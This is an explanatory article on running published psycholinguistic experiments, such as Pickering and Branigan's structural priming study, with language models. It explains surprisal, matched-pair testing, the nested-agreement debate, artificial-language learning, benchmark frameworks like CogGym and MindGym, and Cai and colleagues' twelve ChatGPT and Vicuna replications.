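# Replicating whole psycholinguistic experiments with large language models

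## What is a psycholinguistic experiment, and how can a language model take part in one?

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people understand, produce and learn language. Its main tool is the controlled experiment, in which researchers write sentences that differ in one respect, give them to people, and measure whether the difference changes what people write, choose or judge, or how long they take to read. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Because it takes in and produces text, researchers can give it the materials of many psycholinguistic experiments almost unaltered, and they now repeat published studies with models in place of participants.

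Researchers run psycholinguistic experiments on language models for several reasons. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), which introduces a software package for running these experiments, gives two. The results describe how models handle language, and differences between models and people may show what is particular to human cognition. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024) also suggests practical uses, such as generating hypotheses, checking whether published effects replicate and estimating how large they are. How well a model serves any of these purposes depends on how much of the experiment it receives, because the test sentences are only one part of a study.

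### A human experiment, part by part

Structural priming, or syntactic priming, is the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has recently encountered. English has two structures for describing a transfer. In the prepositional-object structure (PO), the recipient is in a prepositional phrase, as in "The patient showed his hand to the nurse". The double-object structure (DO) has two objects in a row, as in "The patient showed the nurse his hand". The two mean nearly the same thing, so a speaker's choice between them reflects structure more than message.

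Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*, asked how this tendency depends on the verb. In their theory, the mental entry for a verb such as *give* has links to the structures it can appear in, and different verbs share those structures. Using *give* in a DO sentence leaves some activation in both the shared structure and its link to *give*. The theory therefore predicts some priming between different verbs, and more when the verb is repeated.

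Their Experiment 1 tested this with pen and paper. Thirty-six people from the University of Glasgow community completed sentence fragments in a booklet. Some fragments were paired. The first, the prime, was meant to draw out one structure, and the second, the target, came directly after it and allowed either. One prime was "The racing driver showed the torn overall ...". People show overalls to somebody, so the natural ending is a PO one, such as "to the team manager". Replacing "the torn overall" with "the helpful mechanic" makes a DO ending natural, such as "the damaged tyre". The target was "The patient showed ...".

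An *item* consists of a target and all the versions of its prime. Within each item, Pickering and Branigan varied the structure that the prime invited and whether its verb matched the target's (*showed*) or differed from it (*gave*), which made four *conditions*. The target was the same in all four, so its content could not explain a difference between them. The 32 items used nine verbs that had produced both structures in earlier experiments.

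Participants who saw all four versions of the racing driver item would soon become suspicious, so the researchers made four *lists*. Each list contained every item in only one version, with eight items per condition. Each participant completed one list, so everyone contributed to every condition and nobody saw the same item twice. Nine people completed each version of each item.

Of the 224 fragments in the booklets, 160 were *fillers*, which the researchers did not analyse. Most were plain noun phrases, and none contained a verb that allows the PO or DO structure. Fillers hide the purpose of a study and keep the items apart.

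Pickering and Branigan shuffled the *trial order* separately for each booklet, with at least four fillers between items except occasionally near the end. Four fillers do not erase the effect of an earlier prime. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) article on syntactic priming, the effect can survive ten intervening sentences, although the extra priming from a repeated verb fades quickly. Shuffling spreads the remaining effect across the conditions.

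In the *instructions* on the front page, the researchers said they wanted to see what sorts of sentences people produce. They asked participants to write the first grammatical completion that came to mind, as fast as they could, and to answer the items in order without skipping any. Many experiments also include a few *practice* trials, which the researchers discard, so that people can learn the task. Pickering and Branigan report no practice trials. An experimenter answered questions, and the session took about half an hour.

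*Response coding* turns what people wrote into data. The researchers strictly coded each completion as PO, DO or Other. A PO target needed a recipient introduced by *to* and had to have a grammatical DO counterpart. "Handed the latest plan over to the builder" did not count, because *hand over* is a different verb from *hand*. The researchers classified primes by what participants had written, so a fragment meant to invite a DO ending counted as a PO prime if someone finished it that way. This is sensible, since priming should follow the structure produced, but it means that participants' own responses partly determined their conditions.

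The prime was PO or DO in 1,042 trials (90 percent). The table below shows the target completions in those trials. Other responses make up the rest of each row.

| Verb in prime and target | Prime completed as | PO targets | DO targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | PO | 47% | 22% |
| Same | DO | 29% | 38% |
| Different | PO | 40% | 25% |
| Different | DO | 35% | 29% |

The *effect* is the difference between conditions. PO targets rose from 29 percent after a DO prime to 47 percent after a PO prime when the verb was the same, but only from 35 to 40 percent when it was different. Averaged over both structures, targets repeated the prime's structure more often than they would have used it after the other prime, by 17.2 percentage points with the same verb and 4.4 with a different one.

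Researchers use a *statistical test* to judge whether such differences would turn up again with other people and other sentences. Pickering and Branigan ran every analysis of variance twice, once on averages for each participant and once on averages for each item. The overall priming effect and the larger effect for repeated verbs were reliable in both analyses. Priming between different verbs was reliable across items (p < .05) but not across participants (p < .22). They therefore ran a second experiment with 64 new people, 12 new items and two primes before each target, all with different verbs. PO targets rose from 32 to 52 percent, and the effect was reliable in both analyses. In three further experiments, changing the verb's tense, aspect or number between prime and target made no reliable difference to priming.

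Later work supports this pattern. In *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production* (2016), James, Mahowald and colleagues pooled 73 articles and estimated that people who would otherwise use a structure half the time use it 63 percent of the time after a prime, and 77 percent when prime and target share words. They also found that studies of what strengthens or weakens priming had an average statistical power of only 53 percent, so such a study would miss a real influence nearly half the time. Human results are themselves estimates, and some parts of them are more certain than others. The basic priming effect is therefore a much safer benchmark for a model than the exact size of the boost from a repeated verb.

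### Why sentences are a sample too

Researchers treat participants as a sample because they want to know about speakers in general. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argue that the 32 items of an experiment are a sample too, because nobody can test every sentence of a language. A few odd items could produce an effect that new sentences would not show. Repeated measurements of the same participant add a further complication. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, imagine a taste test in which seven cats eat 56 meals of cat food. Results from the same cat resemble each other, so researchers learn less about cats in general than they would from 56 cats eating one meal each.

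A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that takes both samples into account at once, where Pickering and Branigan needed two analyses. It splits each response into an average, the effect of the condition, adjustments for the particular person and item, and noise. In an invented example from Baayen and colleagues, people decide whether a string of letters is a word, and a cue comes either a short or a long time beforehand. One person's response to one item after the short interval breaks down like this:

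522.2 − 19 − 26.2 + 11 − 28.3 + 15.4 ≈ 475 milliseconds

The average after a long interval is 522.2 milliseconds, and the short interval reduces it by 19. This person is fast (−26.2) but gains less than average from the short interval (+11). The item is easy (−28.3), and the remaining 15.4 is noise. The researcher wants to know whether the 19-millisecond effect is large relative to the variation among people and items. Barr and colleagues show by simulation that a model which lets people differ in overall speed, but not in how strongly they respond to the condition, can produce far too many false positives. For a choice such as PO or DO, the same kind of model estimates the odds of one answer against the other instead of a time in milliseconds.

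### Probabilities and text

A language model can respond in an experiment either by assigning probabilities to words that the researcher supplies or by producing words of its own.

At every point in a text, the model gives each possible next word a probability. Researchers usually convert this into *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability of a word given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

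When the logarithm is to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit, so a word that is certain to come has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. When a word has several tokens, researchers usually add up their surprisals, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) does. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 give 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as a single token with a probability of 1/8. Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens in a sentence gives the surprisal of the whole sentence.

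Surprisal is a property of a word in a context. Using it to predict human behavior requires a *linking assumption*, a stated rule that connects the model's output to a human measure. The best-known one goes back to Hale's *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), which used surprisal to predict reading time word by word, with probabilities taken from a grammar and a parser. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) explains the intuition that readers spend longer on a word they did not expect. The priming study would need a different rule. A researcher could place a completed PO or DO prime before the two versions of "The patient showed ...", add up the surprisals of the words in each version, and assume that people would more often write the version with the lower total.

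The other way is to let the model write. It draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, works out new probabilities and draws again. The *temperature* setting controls how random each draw is. Suppose two continuations have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. At a temperature of 1, the model produces them in those proportions. At 0.5 the split becomes about 94 and 6, and at 2 it becomes about 67 and 33. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always produces the likelier continuation. The researcher must collect many responses to estimate the *response distribution*, the share of responses that give each possible answer, and must code the text as Pickering and Branigan coded their booklets.

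The kind of model matters for both methods. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. Given "The patient showed", it continues the text without needing instructions. A *post-trained model* is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions, reason or act as an assistant. This further training also changes the model's probabilities, so the two versions can differ even on identical sentences. An assistant given only a fragment may respond with a question about what the user wants, so researchers normally include instructions. Duan and colleagues describe the two corresponding modes. In text completion, the model continues a preamble, while chat completion sets up a conversation between a user and an assistant and requires an explicit request.

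### From bare stimuli to the whole study

A researcher who gives an experiment to a language model has to decide how many of the experiment's parts to include. The table lists four possible versions, each of which adds to the one above it.

| Point on the range | What the model receives | What it keeps of the human design |
|---|---|---|
| Bare stimuli | The test sentences alone | Items and conditions |
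| One-trial-per-run design | Instructions and a single trial, in a new conversation each time | Also the task and a response to code |
| Multiple-trials-per-run design | Instructions and then many trials, with earlier trials and answers in view | Also lists, fillers and trial order |
| Full replication | Everything a participant received, in the original wording and order | Also the original coding rules and a matching test of the effect |

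A *run* is one conversation with the model that starts with an empty history. Duan and colleagues compare the one-trial-per-run design to a study in which each participant completes only one trial. They recommend several trials per run for strict replications of human experiments. Their software resends the whole conversation, including the answers, with each new fragment so that the model can see earlier trials.

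Real studies do not always fit a single row of the table. Cai and colleagues adapted the 1998 priming experiment for two post-trained models, ChatGPT and Vicuna, and both showed priming. ChatGPT received lists, a random order and many trials per run, much as a person would. But it received 64 fillers instead of 160, and half of the 64 were test items from another experiment. Its instructions also described a sentence completion game in which it should repeat each fragment before continuing it. Each Vicuna run contained only the instructions, one prime and its target, so it needed no lists or fillers. A program coded both models' answers, and the analysis excluded every pair with an Other response, whereas Pickering and Branigan had kept Other targets in their totals. Cai and colleagues list such differences in materials, procedure and context among their study's limitations.

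## What is lost when only the stimuli are tested?

Early language models could not follow instructions, so researchers gave them only the stimuli. From about 2016 the usual method was *matched-pair testing*. The researcher takes two sentences that differ in one respect and checks whether the probabilities the model assigns at the point of interest differ in the expected direction. Many of the sentences came from published human studies. Matched pairs are still a good way to find out what a model has learned about grammar, but they are a much weaker basis for comparing models with people, because the human participants received much more than the sentences.

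### One pair and its score

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, applied the method to garden-path sentences, which lead readers to settle on one structure and then present a word that rules it out. One of their examples is "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". A reader may first take the vet to be the one the dog scratched, which leaves "took off" without a subject. A comma after "scratched" removes the problem. The words "took off" are the same in both versions, so any difference in their surprisal comes from the text before them:

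garden-path effect = surprisal of "took off" without the comma − surprisal of "took off" with the comma

Suppose the surprisal is 15 bits without the comma and 11 bits with it. The effect is then 4 bits, so the words are 16 times less probable without the comma.

Each item had two more versions, with "struggled" in place of "scratched". "Struggled" can't take "the vet" as its object, so a reader who uses this fact should have less trouble without the comma. A model that has learned it should show a smaller garden-path effect for "struggled" than for "scratched".

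Futrell and colleagues built 32 such items from the materials of an earlier psycholinguistic study and ran them through four models. Surprisal was higher without the comma in all four, but the increase was reliably smaller for verbs like "struggled" in only two. Both were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the text so far. They were trained on roughly 90 million and 800 million tokens. The effect of the verb was not reliable in the other two models, which were trained on only about a million tokens, although one of them computed grammatical structure explicitly.

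SyntaxGym, an online platform from 2020, made this kind of test routine. Its test suites divide each sentence into regions and express a prediction as an inequality between surprisals, such as higher surprisal at "took off" when the comma is missing. A model's score is the share of items for which the prediction holds.

Matched pairs can also test meaning. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) took items from studies of the brain's response to words and gave them to BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. In one pair, the first sentence is "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served". The second swaps "customer" and "waitress", so "served" no longer fits. BERT generally gave the better completion a higher probability, but was less sensitive to the difference than people were.

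Another of Ettinger's pairs contrasts "A robin is a ..." with "A robin is not a ...", and BERT was clearly insensitive to the negation. Whether that makes BERT unlike people depends on how the human response is measured. The original experimenters had recorded the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that reflects how expected the word is. Like BERT's predictions, the N400 favored "bird" in both sentences, although people with time to think know that "A robin is not a bird" is false.

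The method takes little work, because one pass through a sentence gives the researcher every number needed and leaves no answers to code. It is also repeatable, because a fixed model gives the same sentence the same probabilities each time. It needs no instructions, so it works with base models and its results cannot depend on how a researcher words a request. Avoiding prompts matters because a model's answers to them can fail to reflect the information in its probabilities, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues.

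### What participants receive besides sentences

One study of grammatical agreement helps show what is lost, because it tested a network and people on the same sentence patterns. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) gave a recurrent network the beginnings of Italian sentences and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the next verb. They also had 61 Italian speakers each read 540 sentences over two sessions of about 45 minutes. The words appeared one at a time, every half second, and participants reported whether the sentence was correct.

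The participants knew from their instructions that some sentences would contain an error of grammar or meaning and that their job was to catch it. The network received only the beginning of a sentence, with no indication that agreement was being tested. A model given only this estimates what text is likely to follow, and many possible continuations have nothing to do with the experiment. If the model scores badly, the researcher cannot tell whether it lacks the grammatical knowledge or whether the context did not prompt it to use that knowledge.

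Each session also began with 40 practice trials, which used different words from the main experiment, and participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback can change the task people think they are doing. In a small pilot study reported in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), researchers asked participants whether one sentence paraphrased another, but marked their answers by whether the first sentence implied the second. Participants judged paraphrases as instructed when they got no feedback, but soon switched to judging implication when they did. A human score after practice and feedback therefore partly reflects what people learned during the experiment, while a model tested only on the stimuli has no chance to learn anything comparable.

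A third of the 540 sentences were fillers. Some contained other grammatical errors, and some were odd in meaning, such as one about a pencil that says something, so participants could not simply check whether each verb was singular or plural. A model that sees one sentence at a time does not need fillers to hide what is being tested, but omitting them still makes the two tasks unequal, because people had to look for any kind of error while the network's score depended on a choice between two forms of one verb. People also made mistakes on easy sentences, which Lakretz and colleagues put down to causes such as lapses of attention, so some of the human error rate comes from the demands of a long and varied task.

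Losing counterbalanced lists matters least, because a researcher can safely test every item in every condition when the language model sees each sentence without earlier context. But a test of one language model has no equivalent of a sample of participants, so the mixed-effects models that Futrell and colleagues used support conclusions about new sentences but not about new speakers.

Earlier trials matter more. By the end of the Italian experiment, each participant had read hundreds of sentences built from a few patterns and a few dozen words, so structures that are rare in ordinary Italian had become familiar. The network processed every sentence as if it were the first, though earlier trials can shift a model's answers too if they stay in its context.

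The usual scoring also discards the response distribution. The network received one point whenever the correct verb form was more probable than the wrong one, so a preference of 51 to 49 counted the same as one of 99 to 1. A network that scores 70 percent may give the correct form slightly more probability in 70 percent of the sentences and much less in the rest. A human score of 70 percent may instead mean that about seven people in ten got each sentence right. Lakretz and colleagues also describe a graded score, the probability of the correct form divided by the summed probability of both forms. This score keeps the strength of the preference but ignores every other word the model might have produced.

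Ettinger's results for BERT are hard to compare with human responses. In one set of items, the larger BERT model's top prediction was the expected word for 35 percent of items, while an average of 74 percent of people had supplied that word. These figures measure different things, since the first is a share of items and the second a share of people. Ettinger warns that even a model's probability for a word is not directly comparable with the proportion of people who choose it. Ettinger also changed the stimuli by dropping items whose expected word was missing from BERT's vocabulary of single words, which reduced one set from 40 items to 34 and another from 120 sentences to 88.

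### The dispute over nested sentences

These omissions became central to an argument about whether models can handle grammar as well as people. The argument concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...". The outer subject, "keys", agrees with "are", and the inner subject, "man", agrees with "holds". A reader has to keep track of both subjects while other nouns interfere.

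Lakretz and colleagues expected trouble with the inner verb because earlier work had traced long-distance agreement in recurrent networks to a very small number of units. If the outer subject occupies those units, no reliable way is left to store the inner subject's number. The Italian network behaved as predicted. When the two subjects differed in number and a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, mostly choosing the form that matched the outer subject. People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject, but they stayed only just above chance (p = 0.028).

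That study used an older type of network. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with Transformers, which underlie current language models and can draw directly on every earlier word. They again compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms, without instructions or examples. When the inner subject stood next to its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds are ...", the English models made few errors, and the largest GPT-2 model was close to perfect. Adding "near the cabinet" between them pushed performance on the inner verb below chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grammatical processing is brittle compared with people's.

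The detailed results are less sweeping than that conclusion. A sentence with three nouns has eight combinations of singular and plural. The four English GPT-2 models fell below chance in one of them, where a singular inner subject sits between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Two RoBERTa models, which fill in blanks as BERT does, fell below chance in two combinations. The researchers compared English models with Italian speakers, because the human benchmark came from the earlier study. They also tested two Italian Transformers, but these did badly even on the outer verb of the simpler sentences, and the researchers considered them undertrained.

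In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Andrew Lampinen objected that people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. He therefore placed example sentences before the test sentence in the models' prompts. According to Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the models were two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the prompts held two or eight examples. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people and surpassed them on some of the more complex sentences, while the larger one outperformed them on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add that the models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested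 in people.

Two examples are still much less practice than the people had, with 40 practice trials per session and feedback throughout. Chinchilla is also larger and newer than GPT-2, so comparing the two papers' results does not show how much the examples contributed. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence of their effect, because it occurred within the same models. GPT-2's errors are still a sound finding about the probabilities it assigns when nothing precedes the sentence, but they do not establish that language models are worse than people at nested grammar, since only the people had a chance to get used to the task.

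Some people doubt that examples in a prompt are a fair counterpart to human training, partly because examples may change what the test measures. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) deliberately left them out to evaluate knowledge that a model had acquired in training, not its ability to adapt to a task in the prompt. Its prompts did include almost the same instructions that people had read, so researchers can supply instructions without examples. This concern is a good reason to report results both with and without examples, but it does not justify the original comparison, because the human scores also reflected adaptation to the task.

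Examples also reduce experimental control, since their content can influence the answers in unexpected ways. Despite this drawback, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* agrees with Lampinen that examples are probably the more productive way to find out what a model can do, but it holds that results without them still count. Its main experiment made conditions equal for people and models by removing the people's training instead of giving the models examples. Each participant answered a single test question with no practice. Studying nested sentences this way would be expensive, because researchers would need almost 33,000 participants, at one sentence each, to collect as many responses as the Italian experiment did.

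A different objection is that people and models have very different memory resources for the task, even when they get the same instructions and examples. People struggle with nested sentences because they have to hold several unfinished parts in mind at once. Lappin attributes the models' advantage to their far better access to earlier text, and treats Lampinen's results as support for that explanation.

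Linguists distinguish *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they manage to do with limited time and memory. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but hardly anyone can understand it at first hearing. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models have no comparable division and so cannot explain why such sentences get harder with each level of nesting. Millière and Rathkopf disagree that models lack this division. They point out that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under study, such as an unclear task or having to answer without intermediate steps. Lampinen's models did improve with more examples.

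Both sides can be partly right because they are asking different questions. Scores as good as people's show that a model can handle nested grammar, but a model that easily handles sentences human readers cannot follow is a poor match for how people process them.

### When the effect depends on a learning phase

In the agreement studies, matching the conditions makes the comparison between people and models fair. In other experiments, the effect does not exist without the rest of the procedure. The clearest case is artificial-language experiments, in which participants first encounter sentences in an invented language and researchers then test what they have learned.

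In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three of these experiments for two OpenAI models, the general-purpose GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. In the first experiment, learners were given nine invented nouns. Some took the regular plural ending *-ka*, as in *mawgka*, and the others had irregular endings. One condition had five regular and four irregular nouns, and the other had three regular and six irregular. Learners then supplied plurals for six new nouns, such as *norg*.

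The two conditions used the same test nouns and differed only in the learning phase, so a researcher who kept only the test items would have no conditions to compare. *Norg* has no correct plural before the learning phase, and the surprisal of *norgka* on its own would carry no information about the rule.

The original study used pictures with short sentences. Ma and Xu replaced these with 13 paragraphs that kept the original frequencies, and ran each model 15 times per condition. The table shows how often *-ka* appeared in the learning phase and how often each group then used it for new nouns.

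| | Five regular, four irregular | Three regular, six irregular |
|---|---|---|
| *-ka* in the learning phase | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults roughly followed the frequency of the ending. Children tended to apply the rule almost everywhere when most nouns were regular and to drop it when most were not. Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini resembled adults, because its two percentages stayed close to the frequencies in the input and did not differ significantly from each other. The lack of a significant difference is the weaker evidence, because the gap between o3-mini's conditions was 19 points, wider than the 13 points in adults, and 15 runs are too few to rule out a real difference. GPT-4o resembled neither adults nor children.

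In the second experiment, the invented language had two kinds of phrase, each made of a marker word and a content word. *Alt* went with words like *deech*, and *erd* with words like *hift*, so "alt deech erd hift" was grammatical. After 24 training sentences, learners judged 96 new ones, half of them grammatical, in four blocks. People made fewer errors from block to block, and did better when the marker words had been more frequent in training. Neither model improved or was affected by the frequency of the markers.

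GPT-4o nevertheless made slightly fewer errors overall than people did. But the human finding was about improvement and frequency, and GPT-4o reproduced neither, so total accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested a success. o3-mini rejected almost every sentence, which is enough to get about half the answers right. When asked how it had decided, it often described comparing each sentence with the training examples, which were still in its context, whereas people had to rely on memory. In the third experiment, on word order in an artificial grammar, both models behaved much as people do.

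### Packaging the procedure

Rebuilding every study by hand is slow, and each conversion can introduce accidental changes. Two projects from 2026 address this by turning experiments into software that can run many of them in the same way. Neither focuses on psycholinguistics, but both required decisions about which parts of a procedure to preserve.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format. Most are about commonsense reasoning, though some involve the use of language in context. For each experiment, a structured file records the instructions, any tutorial, the stimuli, the questions, the rules for randomization and trial order, and the original human data. An AI agent drafts the file, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and sends back corrections until the two match. This takes about an hour per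 experiment. The software can use the same file to produce both a web experiment for new human participants and prompts for a model, so the wording cannot differ between the two versions.

The model still receives less than a person does. CogGym presents one trial per run and runs each trial ten times. The file specifies an order of trials, but the model never sees them in sequence as a participant does. This design suits judgments that depend on a single scenario, but it would eliminate the improvement across blocks in the artificial-language study.

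Wu and colleagues tested 50 models and measured how well their average answers tracked human averages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The best result on text experiments was 0.59, while two halves of the human sample agreed at 0.93. Repeated runs of a model gave nearly identical answers, with far less spread than a group of people. To compare whole response distributions, they had to ask each model what share of responses would fall on each option, a question that no participant had to answer.

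Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, focus more on what happens between trials. Many researchers give a model a transcript of one participant's session and have it predict that person's next response. Cao and colleagues object that the model then always continues from a human's history instead of its own. The transcript may include "you previously chose option A" when the model would almost certainly have chosen B, and the model's own choices never affect later trials.

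The same problem would arise on a small scale in Pickering and Branigan's priming study, where participants' own completions of the primes determined the conditions. A model given someone else's completion is responding to a prime it might never have produced.

Cao and colleagues offer an alternative, MindGym, which rebuilds 25 psychological tasks as interactive environments. The tasks include memory tests, gambling tasks and bargaining games, but no sentence-processing experiments. The model reads the instructions and the current situation, makes a choice, and sees the result. The researchers based the feedback, outcomes and stopping rules on published versions of each task. A program called mini-psych-agent connects the model to the tasks and controls how much of the session it can see. In one setting, the model sees only the instructions and the current trial. The other four settings give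 it its complete history, the last six records, the six most relevant records, or summaries of earlier events alongside recent records.

A model can end up in situations that no participant encountered, so Cao and colleagues had no human choices to compare with the model's there. For each task, they trained a separate network on human data to estimate how likely a person would have been to make the same choice. The score is therefore only as accurate as that network's estimates for unfamiliar situations. Memory raised the scores mainly by making the models' choices more predictable rather than more human-like.

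## What happened when whole sets of experiments were given to language models?

Three years before CogGym and MindGym, Cai and colleagues rebuilt a set of published experiments by hand. They released their first results in 2023 and published the full study in 2024. The full study has 12 experiments, two each on sounds, words, syntax, meaning, discourse, and sensitivity to the other person in a dialogue. The researchers preregistered all 12, putting their materials and planned analyses on record before collecting any data.

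The experiments used two post-trained models. One was ChatGPT, accessed through OpenAI's website between December 2022 and February 2023, when it presumably ran on GPT-3.5. The other was Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters that the Large Model Systems Organization had further trained on more than 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. A script took the human side of each chat, giving the instructions and then the trials. Each model responded to each item 1,000 times at the default temperature. A program coded simple answers such as "round" or "yes", and native English speakers coded the rest without knowing which condition each answer came from.

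### The twelve results

The table shows whether each model reproduced the human pattern. The two percentages in a cell show how often the model gave the response named in the second column, with the conditions in the same order as in that column.

| Task | Human pattern | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the shape an invented word refers to | More "round" answers for round-sounding words (*maluma*) than for spiky-sounding ones (*takete*) | Yes: 79% vs 49% | Yes: 38% vs 32% |
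| Complete a sentence about someone with an invented name | More feminine pronouns for names ending in a vowel (*Pelcra*) than in a consonant (*Pelcrad*) | Yes: 71% vs 25% | Yes: 40% vs 2% |
| Choose between *math* and *mathematics* | More short forms when the sentence makes the meaning predictable than when it does not | No: 26% vs 20% | No: 31% vs 31% |
| Give an associate of an ambiguous word (*post*) | More associates of the "job" meaning after reading *post* in that sense than after reading *job* | Yes: 53% vs 38% | Yes: 32% vs 19% |
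| Complete a prime and then a target | More PO targets after a PO prime than after a DO prime | Yes: 71% vs 58% | Yes: 81% vs 51% |
| Answer a question about "killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle" | More readings in which the poacher has the rifle when the context mentions two poachers than when it mentions one | No: 6% vs 6% | No: 37% vs 36% |
| Answer a question about an implausible sentence | More nonliteral readings of DO sentences than of PO sentences | Yes: 92% vs 56% | No: 54% vs 47% |
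| Answer a trivia question that calls Snoopy the wrong animal | More errors reported for *mouse* than for *cat*, which is closer to *dog* | Yes: 17% vs 13% | No: 1.7% vs 2.2% |
| Continue "Gary feared Anna because ..." or "Gary scared Anna because ..." | More pronouns referring to Anna after *feared* than after *scared* | Yes: 95% vs 0% | Yes: 89% vs 1% |
| Say whether an unstated event happened | More "yes" answers when two sentences together imply the event than when only one suggests it | Yes: 51% vs 26% | No: 25% vs 20% |
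| Give an associate of a word such as *bonnet* | More American meanings for an American partner than for a British one | Yes: 46% vs 36% | Yes: 62% vs 33% |
| Name what a definition describes (*apartment* or *flat*) | More American words for an American partner than for a British one | Yes: 93% vs 91% | Yes: 88% vs 65% |

ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. These counts include every experiment where the difference went in the human direction and was statistically significant, so the effects vary widely in size. For example, ChatGPT's choice of pronoun depended almost entirely on whether the verb was *feared* or *scared*. Its conversation partner had very little effect on whether it chose *apartment* or *flat*, because it nearly always gave the American word.

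### Structural priming

For the priming experiment, Cai and colleagues used 32 pairs of primes and targets modelled on those of the 1998 study, including the one with the racing driver and the patient. Both models showed basic priming and also the *lexical boost*, the extra priming that comes from repeating the verb.

The sizes of the priming effects are harder to compare because the researchers dropped every pair that contained an Other response, about a fifth of the data. In an analysis of 31 of the 32 pairs, ChatGPT's priming effect was 15 percentage points with a repeated verb and 10 with a different one. Vicuna's effects were 38 and 21 points. Removing the Other targets from the 1998 human results as well gives effects of about 25 and 7 points. Repeating the verb therefore boosted priming much less in ChatGPT (5 points) than in people (18 points). Vicuna's boost of 17 points was close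 to the human one, but its priming was stronger overall.

A language model chooses one token at a time. After "The patient showed", it starts a PO sentence if it continues with "his hand" and a DO sentence if it continues with "the nurse". Cai and colleagues argue that the prime could not affect this choice unless the model represented something larger than single words. They leave open whether this is a grammatical structure or an order of meanings, such as mentioning the thing before the recipient.

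The PO primes put a thing after the verb ("the torn overall") and the DO primes put a person there ("the helpful mechanic"), so a model could produce this result by repeating either the sentence structure or only the order of things and people. Human participants could also have done either, so their results have the same ambiguity.

### Ambiguity that context did not resolve

In "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", the rifle may be the weapon the hunter used or something the poacher had. People usually take it as the weapon. But earlier research had found that they more often take such a phrase to describe the noun before it when the context contains several people or things the noun could refer to, such as two poachers, because the phrase then helps identify which one is meant.

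The models read either "There was a hunter and a poacher" or "There was a hunter and two poachers", then the ambiguous sentence, and then one of two questions: "Did the hunter use a rifle?" or "Did the dangerous poacher have a rifle?" A "no" to the first question or a "yes" to the second counted as attaching the rifle to the poacher. The number of poachers made no reliable difference in either model.

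Cai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their items, which is that the word "dangerous" already singles out one of the poachers, so the rifle is not needed to tell them apart. They removed the adjective for Vicuna and still found no reliable effect, but they did not test ChatGPT without it. ChatGPT also attached the rifle to the poacher in only 6 percent of its answers, which left little room for the one-poacher context to lower the figure.

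The kind of question affected Vicuna's answers more than the context did. The model answered "yes" 97 percent of the time when asked whether the hunter used a rifle, and 72 percent of the time when asked whether the poacher had one. Its answers therefore often assigned the rifle to both men. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model may keep both interpretations available, but also that it may just be biased toward answering "yes". The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

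Also, nobody had tested people on these sentences, whose context differed from the one in the original human study, so there were no human averages for comparison. The result shows that two models ignored a cue in these items, but not that people would have used it, which is doubtful given the word "dangerous" in the sentence.

### Implausible sentences

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Readers often assume that the writer left out a word and understand that the daughter received the candle. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational Integration of Noisy Evidence and Prior Semantic Expectations in Sentence Interpretation*, treated this as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy signal. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, state the rule as follows:

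P(intended sentence | perceived sentence) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(intended sentence → perceived sentence)

The first term on the right is how likely someone is to want to say the intended sentence, so it favors plausible meanings. The second term is how likely an error is to turn that sentence into the one the reader sees.

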